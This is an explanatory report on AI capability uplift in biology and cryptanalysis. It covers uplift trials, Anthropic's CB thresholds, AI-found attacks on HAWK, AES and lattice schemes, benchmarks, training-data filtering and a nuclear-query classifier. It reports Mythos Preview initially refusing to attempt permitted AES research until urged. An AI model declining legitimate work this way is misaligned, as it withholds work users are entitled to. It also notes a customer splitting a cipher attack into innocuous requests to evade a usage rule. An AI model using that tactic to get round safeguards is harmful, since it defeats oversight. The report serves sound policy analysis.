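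The models based their designs on a small existing phage, and a later study found that Evo 2's viable genomes stayed close to known sequences, as Chan and colleagues explain. A success rate of one in 20 is also more useful for phages than it would be for human viruses. Researchers can test many phage designs in dishes of bacteria to see which ones kill the bacteria, but they can't use a dish to test how a virus would spread among people.

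A dangerous human pathogen would also need several properties at once, such as reproducing well in people, spreading between them and escaping their immune defences. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed that it worked. But they think the barriers are falling, partly because automated laboratories can test designs and return the results to the model for another attempt. The phage work shows that a model can write a functioning genome, at least with expert help and a good starting point, but it provides little evidence about what a novice could do.

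### Trained scientists and state programmes

Trained scientists already know basic laboratory techniques. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with problems, while scientists from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. State programmes already have specialists and equipment, so their relative gain may be small. But even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with a large laboratory and its own secret data. There is hardly any public evidence on how large these gains are.

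Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the toxic-molecule article, similarly says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI can help researchers identify genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous, and that in doing so it amplifies expertise without removing the need for it. Other experts cited by Digi24 consider use by well-equipped organisations a more immediate risk than use by novices.

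In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. In one case, they planned experiments that might have helped an animal virus spread between mammals. Digi24 adds that legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. Lianhe Zaobao reports that all five cases involved scientists outside the United States and that Anthropic banned their accounts. The cases show that trained people want this help, but not how much they gained from it or whether they meant harm. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from Homeland Security News Wire, says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project.

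Anthropic's safety rules distinguish between help with known weapons and help with new ones. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold (for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the rules, explains that this threshold covers weapons already developed. The CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons.

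Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. It previously covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records the change, which Anthropic calls a clarification.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. The company called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That finding is compatible with the newer CB-2 wording, because a model can help a team of experts considerably without being able to replace the team's best member. Under the earlier wording, the same finding would have put Mythos 5 much closer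 to the threshold.

In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification, CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 either. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, noted that this assessment depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May. Human evaluations can capture more of what an expert team does, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

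These classifications are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. The *International AI Safety Report* says developers have added safeguards partly as a precaution, so treating a model as CB-1 does not prove that it could take a novice all the way to a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI also write their own thresholds and run the tests themselves. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced actors still deserves some weight because the company has a commercial reason to play such risks down, although the warning is also advertising for the model's capabilities.

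### What a more decisive trial would need

A repeat of the 2025 trial with the same number of people could miss a substantial effect again. Suppose a fraction *p*₁ of novices succeed with the internet alone and *p*₂ with AI. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

*n* = 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

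people. With the success rates that Hong and colleagues had expected, the formula gives 72 per group, close to the 75 they planned for. With the 6.6% that the internet group actually achieved, the numbers are very different.

| Effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the success rate | 13.2% | about 350 |
| Adds 15 percentage points | 21.6% | about 90 |
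| Multiplies the success rate by five | 33% | about 35 |

A trial the size of the 2025 one would therefore detect a fivefold effect easily but would often miss a doubling. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift. This forecast concerns a hypothetical result, but it gives researchers an idea of which effects would matter most to policy.

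A better novice trial would use current models and give people more practice with them. It would also have participants complete a harmless project from start to finish, including obtaining the supplies. Trained biologists need a separate trial that sets problems outside their specialty and measures the time they take and the quality of their work, as well as whether they succeed. Expert teams are even harder to study, because there are fewer of them and researchers have to decide what counts as success on a new problem. METR recommends starting pilot studies of experts now. An open trial could not reproduce a state programme's classified data and facilities, so evidence about states will have to come partly from intelligence agencies.

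The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in government funding, according to Hindustan Times, so it could afford several such trials. But METR considers a shortage of people able to run them a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes a new trial about every six months, because the results of even a careful trial soon apply only to older models. It also warns that trials may underestimate real uplift if participants are slow to learn how to use AI well.

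This timetable works only if a developer can strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result. For an open-weight model, the trial would need to happen before release.

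## What AI systems can do in cryptanalysis

The 2025 laboratory trial could not settle how much AI helps a novice. Claims in cryptanalysis are often easier to settle, because someone who claims to have broken a code may be able to prove it by running the attack. Several attacks that AI systems found in 2026 were confirmed this way.

A report that AI has "broken" a code may refer to a proposed standard that nobody relies on yet, a scheme weakened by using fewer rounds or a shorter key, or a deployed system that protects real data. The AI-found attacks that researchers have published and run worked against proposed standards and weakened schemes.

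### How to measure an attack

Cryptanalysts express the work in an attack as a power of two. Adding 1 to the exponent doubles the work, and adding 10 multiplies it by about a thousand. A computer that performs 2³⁰ operations a second, or about a billion, would need these times:

| Operations | Time on one computer |
|---|---|
| 2³⁸ | about 4 minutes |
| 2⁶⁴ | about 540 years |
| 2⁸⁹ | about 18 billion years |
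| 2¹²⁸ | about 10²² years |

Ten thousand such computers would finish 2⁶⁴ operations in about 20 days. The comparison is rough because an "operation" may be one small step in one attack and the encryption of a whole block of data in another.

An attack also needs memory and data. Researchers often assume that the attacker can choose messages, have the owner encrypt them under the secret key, and see the results. These messages are called chosen plaintexts. A fast attack is still useless if it needs more of them than anyone could produce.

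For ciphers that work in rounds, each extra round can make an attack enormously harder. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best attacks on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), one of the most widely used ciphers, take roughly 2¹⁶ operations against five rounds, 2⁴⁰ against six and 2¹⁰⁰ against seven. The seventh round multiplies the work by about a billion billion. An attack on seven of the ten rounds in AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, is therefore far less than 70% of the way to breaking the full cipher.

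Researchers can test a practical attack with a "security game". One program holds a secret key and answers only the queries that a real attacker could make. The attack program wins if it recovers the key, forges a signature or defeats the scheme in some other specified way. The researchers then repeat the game with a new key. They can check the attack this way without anyone having to understand why it works. An attack that needs 2⁸⁹ operations would take too long to run, so somebody has to check the mathematics by hand or with proof-checking software.

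### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in the US standards institute NIST's 2022 call for more digital signature schemes that could resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced on 28 July that the company's Mythos Preview model had found a better attack on it.

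HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, HAWK's public key describes a simple grid in a confusing way, and the private key reveals the simple description. A symmetry of a grid is a movement that leaves it looking the same, such as a quarter turn of graph paper. Earlier researchers had proved that knowing a suitable hidden symmetry would make HAWK much easier to attack, but nobody knew how to find one. Mythos Preview worked out how to compute one from the public key. According to Xakep's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026), the attack then uses the symmetry to produce an equivalent private key, which lets the attacker sign messages in the owner's name.

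The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for all three sizes of HAWK. The figures for the two larger sizes count elementary logic operations, so they are not directly comparable with those for HAWK-256.

| Version | Purpose | Work before | Work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Weakened version for testing attacks | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for real use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 4 trillion times |
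| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for real use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 10³² times |

Anthropic published a program that recovers a HAWK-256 key in an average of 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It can also generate new keys to attack, so others can check that it works. Recovering HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024 keys remains far from feasible.

The company described the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is only roughly true of the two larger versions, whose estimated exponents fall by 28% and 37%. The work still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the keys. But people were interested in HAWK because it was efficient, and larger keys would have removed much of that advantage. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* quotes Sophie Schmieg, a post-quantum cryptography expert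 at Google, as saying, "Basically, HAWK is dead." Xakep reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process because simple repairs would have left it uncompetitive.

Candidates have failed late in a NIST process before. SIKE, another post-quantum scheme, had reached the fourth round of an earlier one when researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK did less damage, but it was new in how little human expertise it required.

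The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, reading the literature and running experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was effective.

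No comparison group tried to break HAWK without AI, so this was not an uplift trial. The two years of human review are a poor substitute for a comparison group because nobody knows how many hours skilled people spent looking for this particular symmetry. Anthropic also reports what its successes cost, but not how often similar efforts failed.

### Seven-round AES

In Anthropic's other main result, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES-128, a cipher that protects data all over the world. The weakened version has seven rounds instead of the full ten.

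Earlier researchers had attacked this version with a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker stores intermediate results in a huge table, then works from the other end of the cipher and looks for matches. At one stage, the attacker had to try all 256 possible values of one byte and look up each result. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for every value of that byte, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with further improvements the net gain is between 200 and 800 times, depending on the measure used.

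Even so, the attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts. A billion computers, each encrypting a billion blocks a second, would take more than a million years to produce them. The benchmark paper by Fluri and colleagues lists an older attack that needs 2⁹⁷ chosen plaintexts, or 256 times fewer, but takes about 2⁹⁹ operations. The new attack therefore needs more data but less computing, and neither attack is practical.

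Anthropic's researchers could not run the attack on seven-round AES. Xakep reports that the researchers recovered a complete key only from a toy AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For AES itself, they estimated the resources needed for separate stages and extrapolated.

The model took about a week to find the attack. At first it refused to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on existing attacks. A researcher with no expertise in cryptography told it to look for new ideas and then, over three days, sent three more messages urging it not to settle for easy targets. The model produced about a billion tokens (short pieces of text) while finding and refining the attack. Two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that the attack was correct.

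Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considered the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He was concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied familiar tools more thoroughly than anyone before it, and he expects AI to excel at this kind of work. He called the AES result "much, much less interesting", a modest improvement on work from 2013. Nobody can run the AES attack, which takes 2⁸⁹ operations, so he also doubted whether the calculated speed-up would remain once the details were fully worked out. But he was impressed that a model could understand, combine and extend existing attacks with so little human help.

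Anthropic described some preliminary attacks that are easier to check than the one on AES. The Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA), part of an international standard for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best previous attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts and 2⁸⁶ operations. Mythos Preview's attack uses fewer than 2³⁰ plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. Measured by the resources an attack needs, these are much larger advances than the one on AES, because anyone with a computer can now run attacks that were previously infeasible. Neither attack affects the full cipher, and in July Anthropic was still working out why some LEA keys were harder to recover than others.

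### CryptanalysisBench

These examples show what one company's model did on targets the company chose. CryptanalysisBench is a broader test. Fluri and colleagues, who include researchers at ETH Zurich and Anthropic, assembled its 191 tasks, mostly from four NIST competitions. In each task, an AI agent receives a scheme's source code and must write a program that wins a security game. The schemes include ciphers, signature schemes and hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint.

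In March 2026, a survey still reported that language models failed comprehensively at cryptanalysis. Many earlier tests had used toy ciphers such as Vigenère, which people learned to break in the 19th century. Fluri and colleagues instead tested five general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2) on schemes that experts had seriously proposed.

| Part of the benchmark | Contents | Result |
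|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 49 schemes with known practical attacks | Each model broke 32 to 42 of them (65% to 86%) |
| Tier 2, full strength | 142 schemes with no known practical attack | Each model broke 6 to 12 |
| Tier 2, weakened | Versions with shorter keys, fewer rounds or other reductions | Each model broke 24 to 61 |
| Challenge set | Seven prominent ciphers, reduced to a number of rounds where the best known attack is too slow to run | Far from solved |

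The Tier 1 scores are hard to interpret because the models could have read about the attacks during training. The researchers examined records of the agents' work to see whether the agents had remembered or found each attack. Many had found a different attack or a variant of the published one, which suggests that memory does not explain all of the scores. Models that failed had usually identified the right kind of attack but ran out of budget before turning it into working code. A larger budget would probably raise the scores, and Mythos 5 pulled well ahead of the others when it had more computing power.

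The models also found two flaws that, as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported. The first was in SpoC, a scheme that both encrypts a message and detects tampering, and a losing candidate in NIST's competition for lightweight cryptography. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found how to recover its full 128-bit key, starting from the same two queries, without weakening the scheme. Mythos 5 also found an attack on KINDI, a losing candidate for post-quantum encryption, by observing how the scheme reacted to altered messages. KINDI's designers had published a proof that such attacks would fail, and the attack exposed an error in the proof.

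Some of the other Tier 2 successes are less impressive. In LIMA and DAGS, for example, the models exploited weaknesses that came from vague specifications. Claude Opus 4.8 helped design many of the weakened versions, and it sometimes accidentally introduced flaws that the models then exploited. The count of 24 to 61 therefore partly reflects mistakes in the test.

Most of Tier 2 remained unbroken, and the challenge set, which includes AES and the widely deployed cipher ChaCha, remains far from solved. GLM-5.2, which scored lowest in Tier 1, is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it can get help reproducing about two-thirds of the known attacks. The score overstates the value of that help, because the attacks are already published.

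### Practical results for under $1,000

On 20 November 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University reported more attacks on weakened versions of hash functions. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen practical results on Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard, and on AES used as a hash function. The language models cost less than $1,000 in total, excluding the computers that ran the attacks and the researchers' time. One of the researchers, Xiaoyun Wang, had earlier helped break MD5, a once widely used hash function.

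A hash function should make it impractical to find a collision, which is a pair of different messages with the same fingerprint. Someone who could produce collisions at will might get a harmless document signed and then attach the signature to a harmful one. Liu and colleagues found a collision for a six-round version of Keccak with a 160-bit fingerprint, solving a public challenge that had been open for 15 years. Random search would have needed about 2⁸⁰ attempts. The collision does not threaten standard SHA-3, which has 24 rounds and a larger internal state.

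Another result is a collision in seven-round AES used as a hash function, which a laptop found in 9.17 seconds. It solves a different problem from Anthropic's attack on seven rounds, so the short time does not make it a stronger result. In this use, AES has no secret key to recover, and the attacker can calculate every step. The collision does not help anyone read an encrypted message.

Liu and colleagues set targets and computing budgets, then left most of the work to AI agents, some running on open-weight models. The agents first attacked versions of the targets small enough to break in practice, because a working attack confirmed that their mathematics was right, and then moved to harder versions. Other agents tried to refute each claim. The researchers had noticed that models often abandon approaches because published work describes them as blocked, as Mythos Preview did with AES, and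 at other times produce long arguments with subtle errors.

The team supplied its own checking programs. This is not a serious weakness for a collision, because the preprint includes both messages and anyone can compute their fingerprints with other software in milliseconds. But publishing the messages does not show that outsiders have checked them, let alone all thirteen results.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

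On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper concerns the mathematics behind two deployed standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST published in 2024. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on secret keys and ML-DSA to sign data, and both are meant to resist quantum computers.

The security of the two standards depends on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. In the plain version, the corresponding lattice has no pattern. The standards use a patterned, or structured, version because it makes keys shorter and calculations faster. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker could exploit the pattern.

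Anthropic's algorithm, which needs a quantum computer, solves some structured versions in quasi-polynomial time. The work still grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than exponentially. A method like this can be much better for enormous problems and much worse for real ones. Suppose an older attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 operations on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)⁴. These formulas are invented, but they show the effect:

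| Problem size *n* | Exponent for the older attack | Exponent for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 4,096 |
| 65,536 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 160,000 |

The new attack is faster only in the last row, where neither attack could ever be run. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says its real algorithm is likewise faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic tried to extend it into a practical threat and failed.

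Outside cryptographers agreed that the attack is impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has 21 members from institutions including MIT and Stanford, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic had shown its results to several of them on 16 November. The group initially judged that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, rather than operations. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that the attack would matter only if there were quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

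IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* describes another limit the group identified. The new algorithm's long-run advantage appears when the blocks grow, but the standards keep block size fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks. Even much stronger versions of ML-KEM, designed in the usual way, would therefore not give the algorithm that advantage.

The group nevertheless expects others to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether improvements could reduce the required computation enough to matter. Anthropic still ranks the two standards among the strongest public-key schemes, but it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and, because of its other three papers, more confidence in unstructured ones. The results have no bearing on RSA.

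Nobody can test such an attack by running it, because the machine it needs does not exist. Anthropic's researchers instead wrote the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Mallory Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that verifying a proof does not by itself show what the result means for security. In this case, the proof was correct, but the attack does not affect any key in use.

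Work with an OpenAI model had led to a related algorithm in July. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with finding its main result in conversation with the author, who then verified and simplified it. The problem is closely connected to LWE, but the algorithm is not an attack on standard LWE because it needs a larger number of specially prepared quantum states than the known way of converting LWE into this problem can supply.

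The review group also mentioned recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. On large enough lattices, these attacks take slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's claim to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the work needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. OpenAI announced the disproof on 26 October after checking it in Lean. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, no outsider had validated it at that point, but three specialists, including two of the researchers behind the hypothesis, had agreed to examine it. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that one of the three, Ryan Williams of MIT, asked whether the disproof endangered encryption. OpenAI had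 looked into this and was reasonably confident that it did not.

### Prospects for deployed systems

Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes than against ciphers such as AES. Cipher designers combine many messy operations that are hard to untangle, and they can add more. Public-key schemes depend on a handful of mathematical problems that are hard to solve without the private key. Green thinks too few researchers have studied these problems, even old ones such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attack remains.

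The evidence from 2026 only partly fits his expectation. The results for HAWK, a public-key scheme, and AES, which was hardly affected, fit it. But the models also found practical attacks on full-strength SpoC and a weakened version of LEA, neither of which is a public-key scheme. A scheme's obscurity may matter as much as its type. AES has been studied intensely for 25 years, while Anthropic believes that many ciphers in current use have had less study than they deserve. If that is right, the first deployed system that AI breaks may be one that few cryptographers have examined.

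Both Green and Anthropic expect the shortage of people who can check results to slow research. The shortage would do little to slow an attacker, who could test a practical attack on a deployed system by running it. The AES and lattice results took expert effort to check because nobody could run them.

No such attack is public. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the NSA's 2 December warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice results. The technical details of that discovery remain undisclosed.

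## Whether a dangerous skill can be separated from general ability

The AI systems behind these attacks were general-purpose models. If developers can remove a dangerous skill from such a model, or restrict it to vetted users, governments can regulate that skill and leave the rest of AI alone. If the skill comes with general reasoning, controlling it means controlling the most capable models as a whole, with the economic costs that Horowitz and Kahn describe.

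Experiments have been fairly successful at separating knowledge of a hazardous subject from the rest of what a model learns. Code-breaking will probably be much harder to separate.

### Biological models trained without viruses

One way to keep a model from learning a skill is to leave the relevant data out of its training. The developers of Evo 2, one of the genome models used to design phages, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. Benchmarks such as *ViroBench* (2026) score Evo 2 on viral sequences, but there is no version to compare it with that had the missing genomes in its original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that we therefore don't know how much ability Evo 2 lost.

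They made that comparison with another model, ESM-2, which learns from protein sequences. They trained it from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory measurements, and 0 means no relationship.

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins, smallest to largest model | Gain on other proteins |
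|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Viral proteins left out | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Filtering therefore cost the model almost two-thirds of the improvement on viruses that came with size, and practically nothing elsewhere.

The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while scores for influenza's family fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered model was best at predicting retrovirus sequences, so its scores there had the most room to fall. A filter that works on average may therefore do little to reduce a model's ability with influenza, which has caused several pandemics.

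The study gives more support to narrow data rules like those of Bloomfield and colleagues, which restrict a small amount of data and leave the rest open. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some viruses out of the training data, the effect in a mid-sized model was mostly limited to the missing families. Proteins from viruses that infect people made up 0.11% of the database. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 42 times as many entries, but increased the loss on viral sequences by a factor of only about 1.6.

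### Filtering what language models read

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried the same approach with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strict filter deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

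The researchers then tested the models on dual-use biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The team found no drop in their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But even the unfiltered model was weak, because the team stopped training it once it got about half of the original questions right.

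Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It got slightly worse at biology but not at other subjects.

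Both this study and the one on proteins found that filtering had more effect in larger models. That is promising, because leading models are much larger than the ones tested. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses or from material it looks up. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Later training can also restore some of the abilities that filtering removes.

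Instead of leaving the data out, a developer can confine what the model learns from it to a removable part. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. If *x* is what enters the layer, the layer computes

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the core. The developer can later turn that module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public, without training two models.

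The researchers made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject from the training data. Modules may also work better than filtering when some of the data is mislabelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a similar method removed more knowledge than filtering did in that case.

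Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, but this is a poor measure of some skills. They trained the cybersecurity module on research papers and the core on a large collection of ordinary software. A model that predicts security papers badly might still be good at finding flaws in programs.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Much of virology is precise knowledge of this kind, but mathematical reasoning is not, because a model can learn it from textbooks, software and almost any careful argument.

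### The classifier for nuclear questions

Developers can also leave the knowledge in a model and watch for people trying to misuse it. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) for questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. They prepared the list so that they could share it without revealing more sensitive secrets.

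The partners tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Since all the errors were missed weapons queries, about 73% of the prompts must have concerned weapons (3.8 ÷ 5.2). That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts if the total was close to 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 80.

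Small error rates matter because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is innocent. If 1 in 10,000 nuclear conversations concerned building a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case it caught. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

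The classifier is good evidence that a company can block questions on a subject when a government already knows which ones are dangerous and few honest users need to ask them. Cryptography doesn't meet the second condition, because honest users routinely ask the dangerous questions.

### Code-breaking as mathematics

The attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES came from a general-purpose model, and so did the results in CryptanalysisBench. Matthew Green thought the HAWK attack came from applying familiar tools thoroughly, a skill useful throughout mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that the NSA issued its December warning out of concern that AI systems are becoming good enough at mathematical problems in general to endanger cryptography.

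These results do not prove that the skill is inseparable from general ability, because none of them includes a comparison with an equally strong model that had learned no cryptography. But such a model would probably do well, because the full description of a standard cipher is public, and an attack on its mathematics can be worked out from that description by reasoning and calculation. With a virus, researchers usually have to measure a mutation's effects in a laboratory. A filter would also do little to stop a model from reading about cryptography while it works, as the copies of Mythos Preview did when they attacked HAWK.

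Defenders need the same skill as attackers. A cryptographer tests a signature scheme by trying to forge signatures. A successful forgery is both a reason to withdraw the scheme and a way to exploit it. After Anthropic published its lattice papers in November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group called for more investment in cryptanalysis, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser, said that AI should help design future standards if the results hold. A model without the skill could not do this work. The NSA's reported request would leave the skill in the models and restrict who does the research.

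### Trying to write the rule

Suppose that a legislature wants to license models able to break a standard cipher without affecting models that solve hard mathematics. The obvious wording is:

> *A developer needs a licence for any model that can break a standard cipher.*

No model is publicly known to break full-strength AES, so for AES this rule would apply only once a model could already do the damage. Failing a test would not be enough to clear a model, because many of the failures in CryptanalysisBench came from running out of budget. The rule would also cover only standards, and HAWK was still a candidate, so a model that broke it would have needed no licence.

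The legislature could set an earlier threshold:

> *A developer needs a licence for any model that breaks half of the schemes in a public test.*

Inspectors could measure this, but the rule would cover general-purpose models that the legislature wanted to leave alone. In CryptanalysisBench, all five general-purpose models broke at least 65% of the schemes with known practical attacks, and one of the five was an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A higher threshold might just select the models that are best at mathematics.

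A law that exempted models not built for code-breaking would exempt the general-purpose models that found the attacks. The legislature could instead name the mathematics, such as factoring large numbers or solving lattice problems, but these are ordinary research subjects. It also couldn't list all the relevant mathematics in advance. For example, OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic puzzle, but recent attacks on structured lattices build on it.

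A rule about conduct comes closer:

> *Anyone who uses a model to attack a cipher in current use must register the work first.*

This rule wouldn't restrict mathematicians, and a company could enforce it for research on its own computers. But a customer could split an attack into equations that never mention a cipher, much as Narayanan and Kapoor's imagined fraudster splits a scam into innocent requests. The rule would also burden people who test ciphers to make them safer, and it governs research instead of separating one kind of model from another.

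For pathogens, the legislature might write:

> *A developer needs a licence for any model that can design changes making a listed virus spread more easily between people.*

The subject is much easier to define here. Officials can list viruses, and Maiwald and colleagues sorted viral proteins into narrower and narrower groups, from all viruses down to influenza A. The rule would not cover a model that predicts the structure of plant proteins or one that proves theorems. A developer could also try to comply by leaving out data on the listed viruses, which would do little harm to the model's other uses if the ESM-2 results hold more widely.

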